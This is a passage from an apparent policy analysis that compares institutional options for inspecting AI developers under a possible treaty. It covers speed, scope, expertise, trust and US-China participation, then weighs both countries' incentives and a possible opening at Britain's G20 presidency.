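| Existing body in its own field | Months for advice, years for new powers | Chemical or nuclear weapons | Strong on weapons, weak on AI | Fairly high | Both are members, but neither has offered access to models |
| New agency | Years, perhaps decades | Whatever the treaty covers | It would have to recruit | Depends on votes and funding | Neither signed the September statement |
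| US-China agreement | Fast after a political decision | Developers in both countries | Strong on both | None, but each side checks the other | It depends entirely on them, and there is little sign of interest |
| Network of evaluators | Already at work | Whatever members choose to test | Strongest on AI | Low in Chinese eyes | The United States is a member and China is not |
| No arms control | Export controls already exist | Chips and technology, not models | Customs and intelligence services | None | It is a policy against China |

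The options that can start soonest require very little of the two countries that matter most. The network has the best testers, but China is not a member. Both countries belong to the OPCW, but it has hardly any AI staff. A new agency could in principle do well on every criterion except speed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues consider only what a treaty's inspectorate should look like, not whether the treaty is politically achievable. That is reasonable for a design study, but it leaves out how governments could reach such a treaty.

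The United States and China both have some reason to take part. American officials would like to know what Chinese developers have before the model weights are published online, and Chinese officials would like better chips. Each country also has reason to fear an accident in the other's laboratories. But the United States would be opening the more advanced of the two countries' AI companies to inspection, and China would be letting foreigners into a political system that doesn't welcome them. Governments have overcome such reluctance out of fear before, when they quickly agreed on accident warnings after Chernobyl, but agreeing to warn others is a much smaller concession than agreeing to let inspectors in.

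Without a scare of that kind, the next chance may come from Britain's presidency of the G20, which includes all six large powers missing from the September statement.
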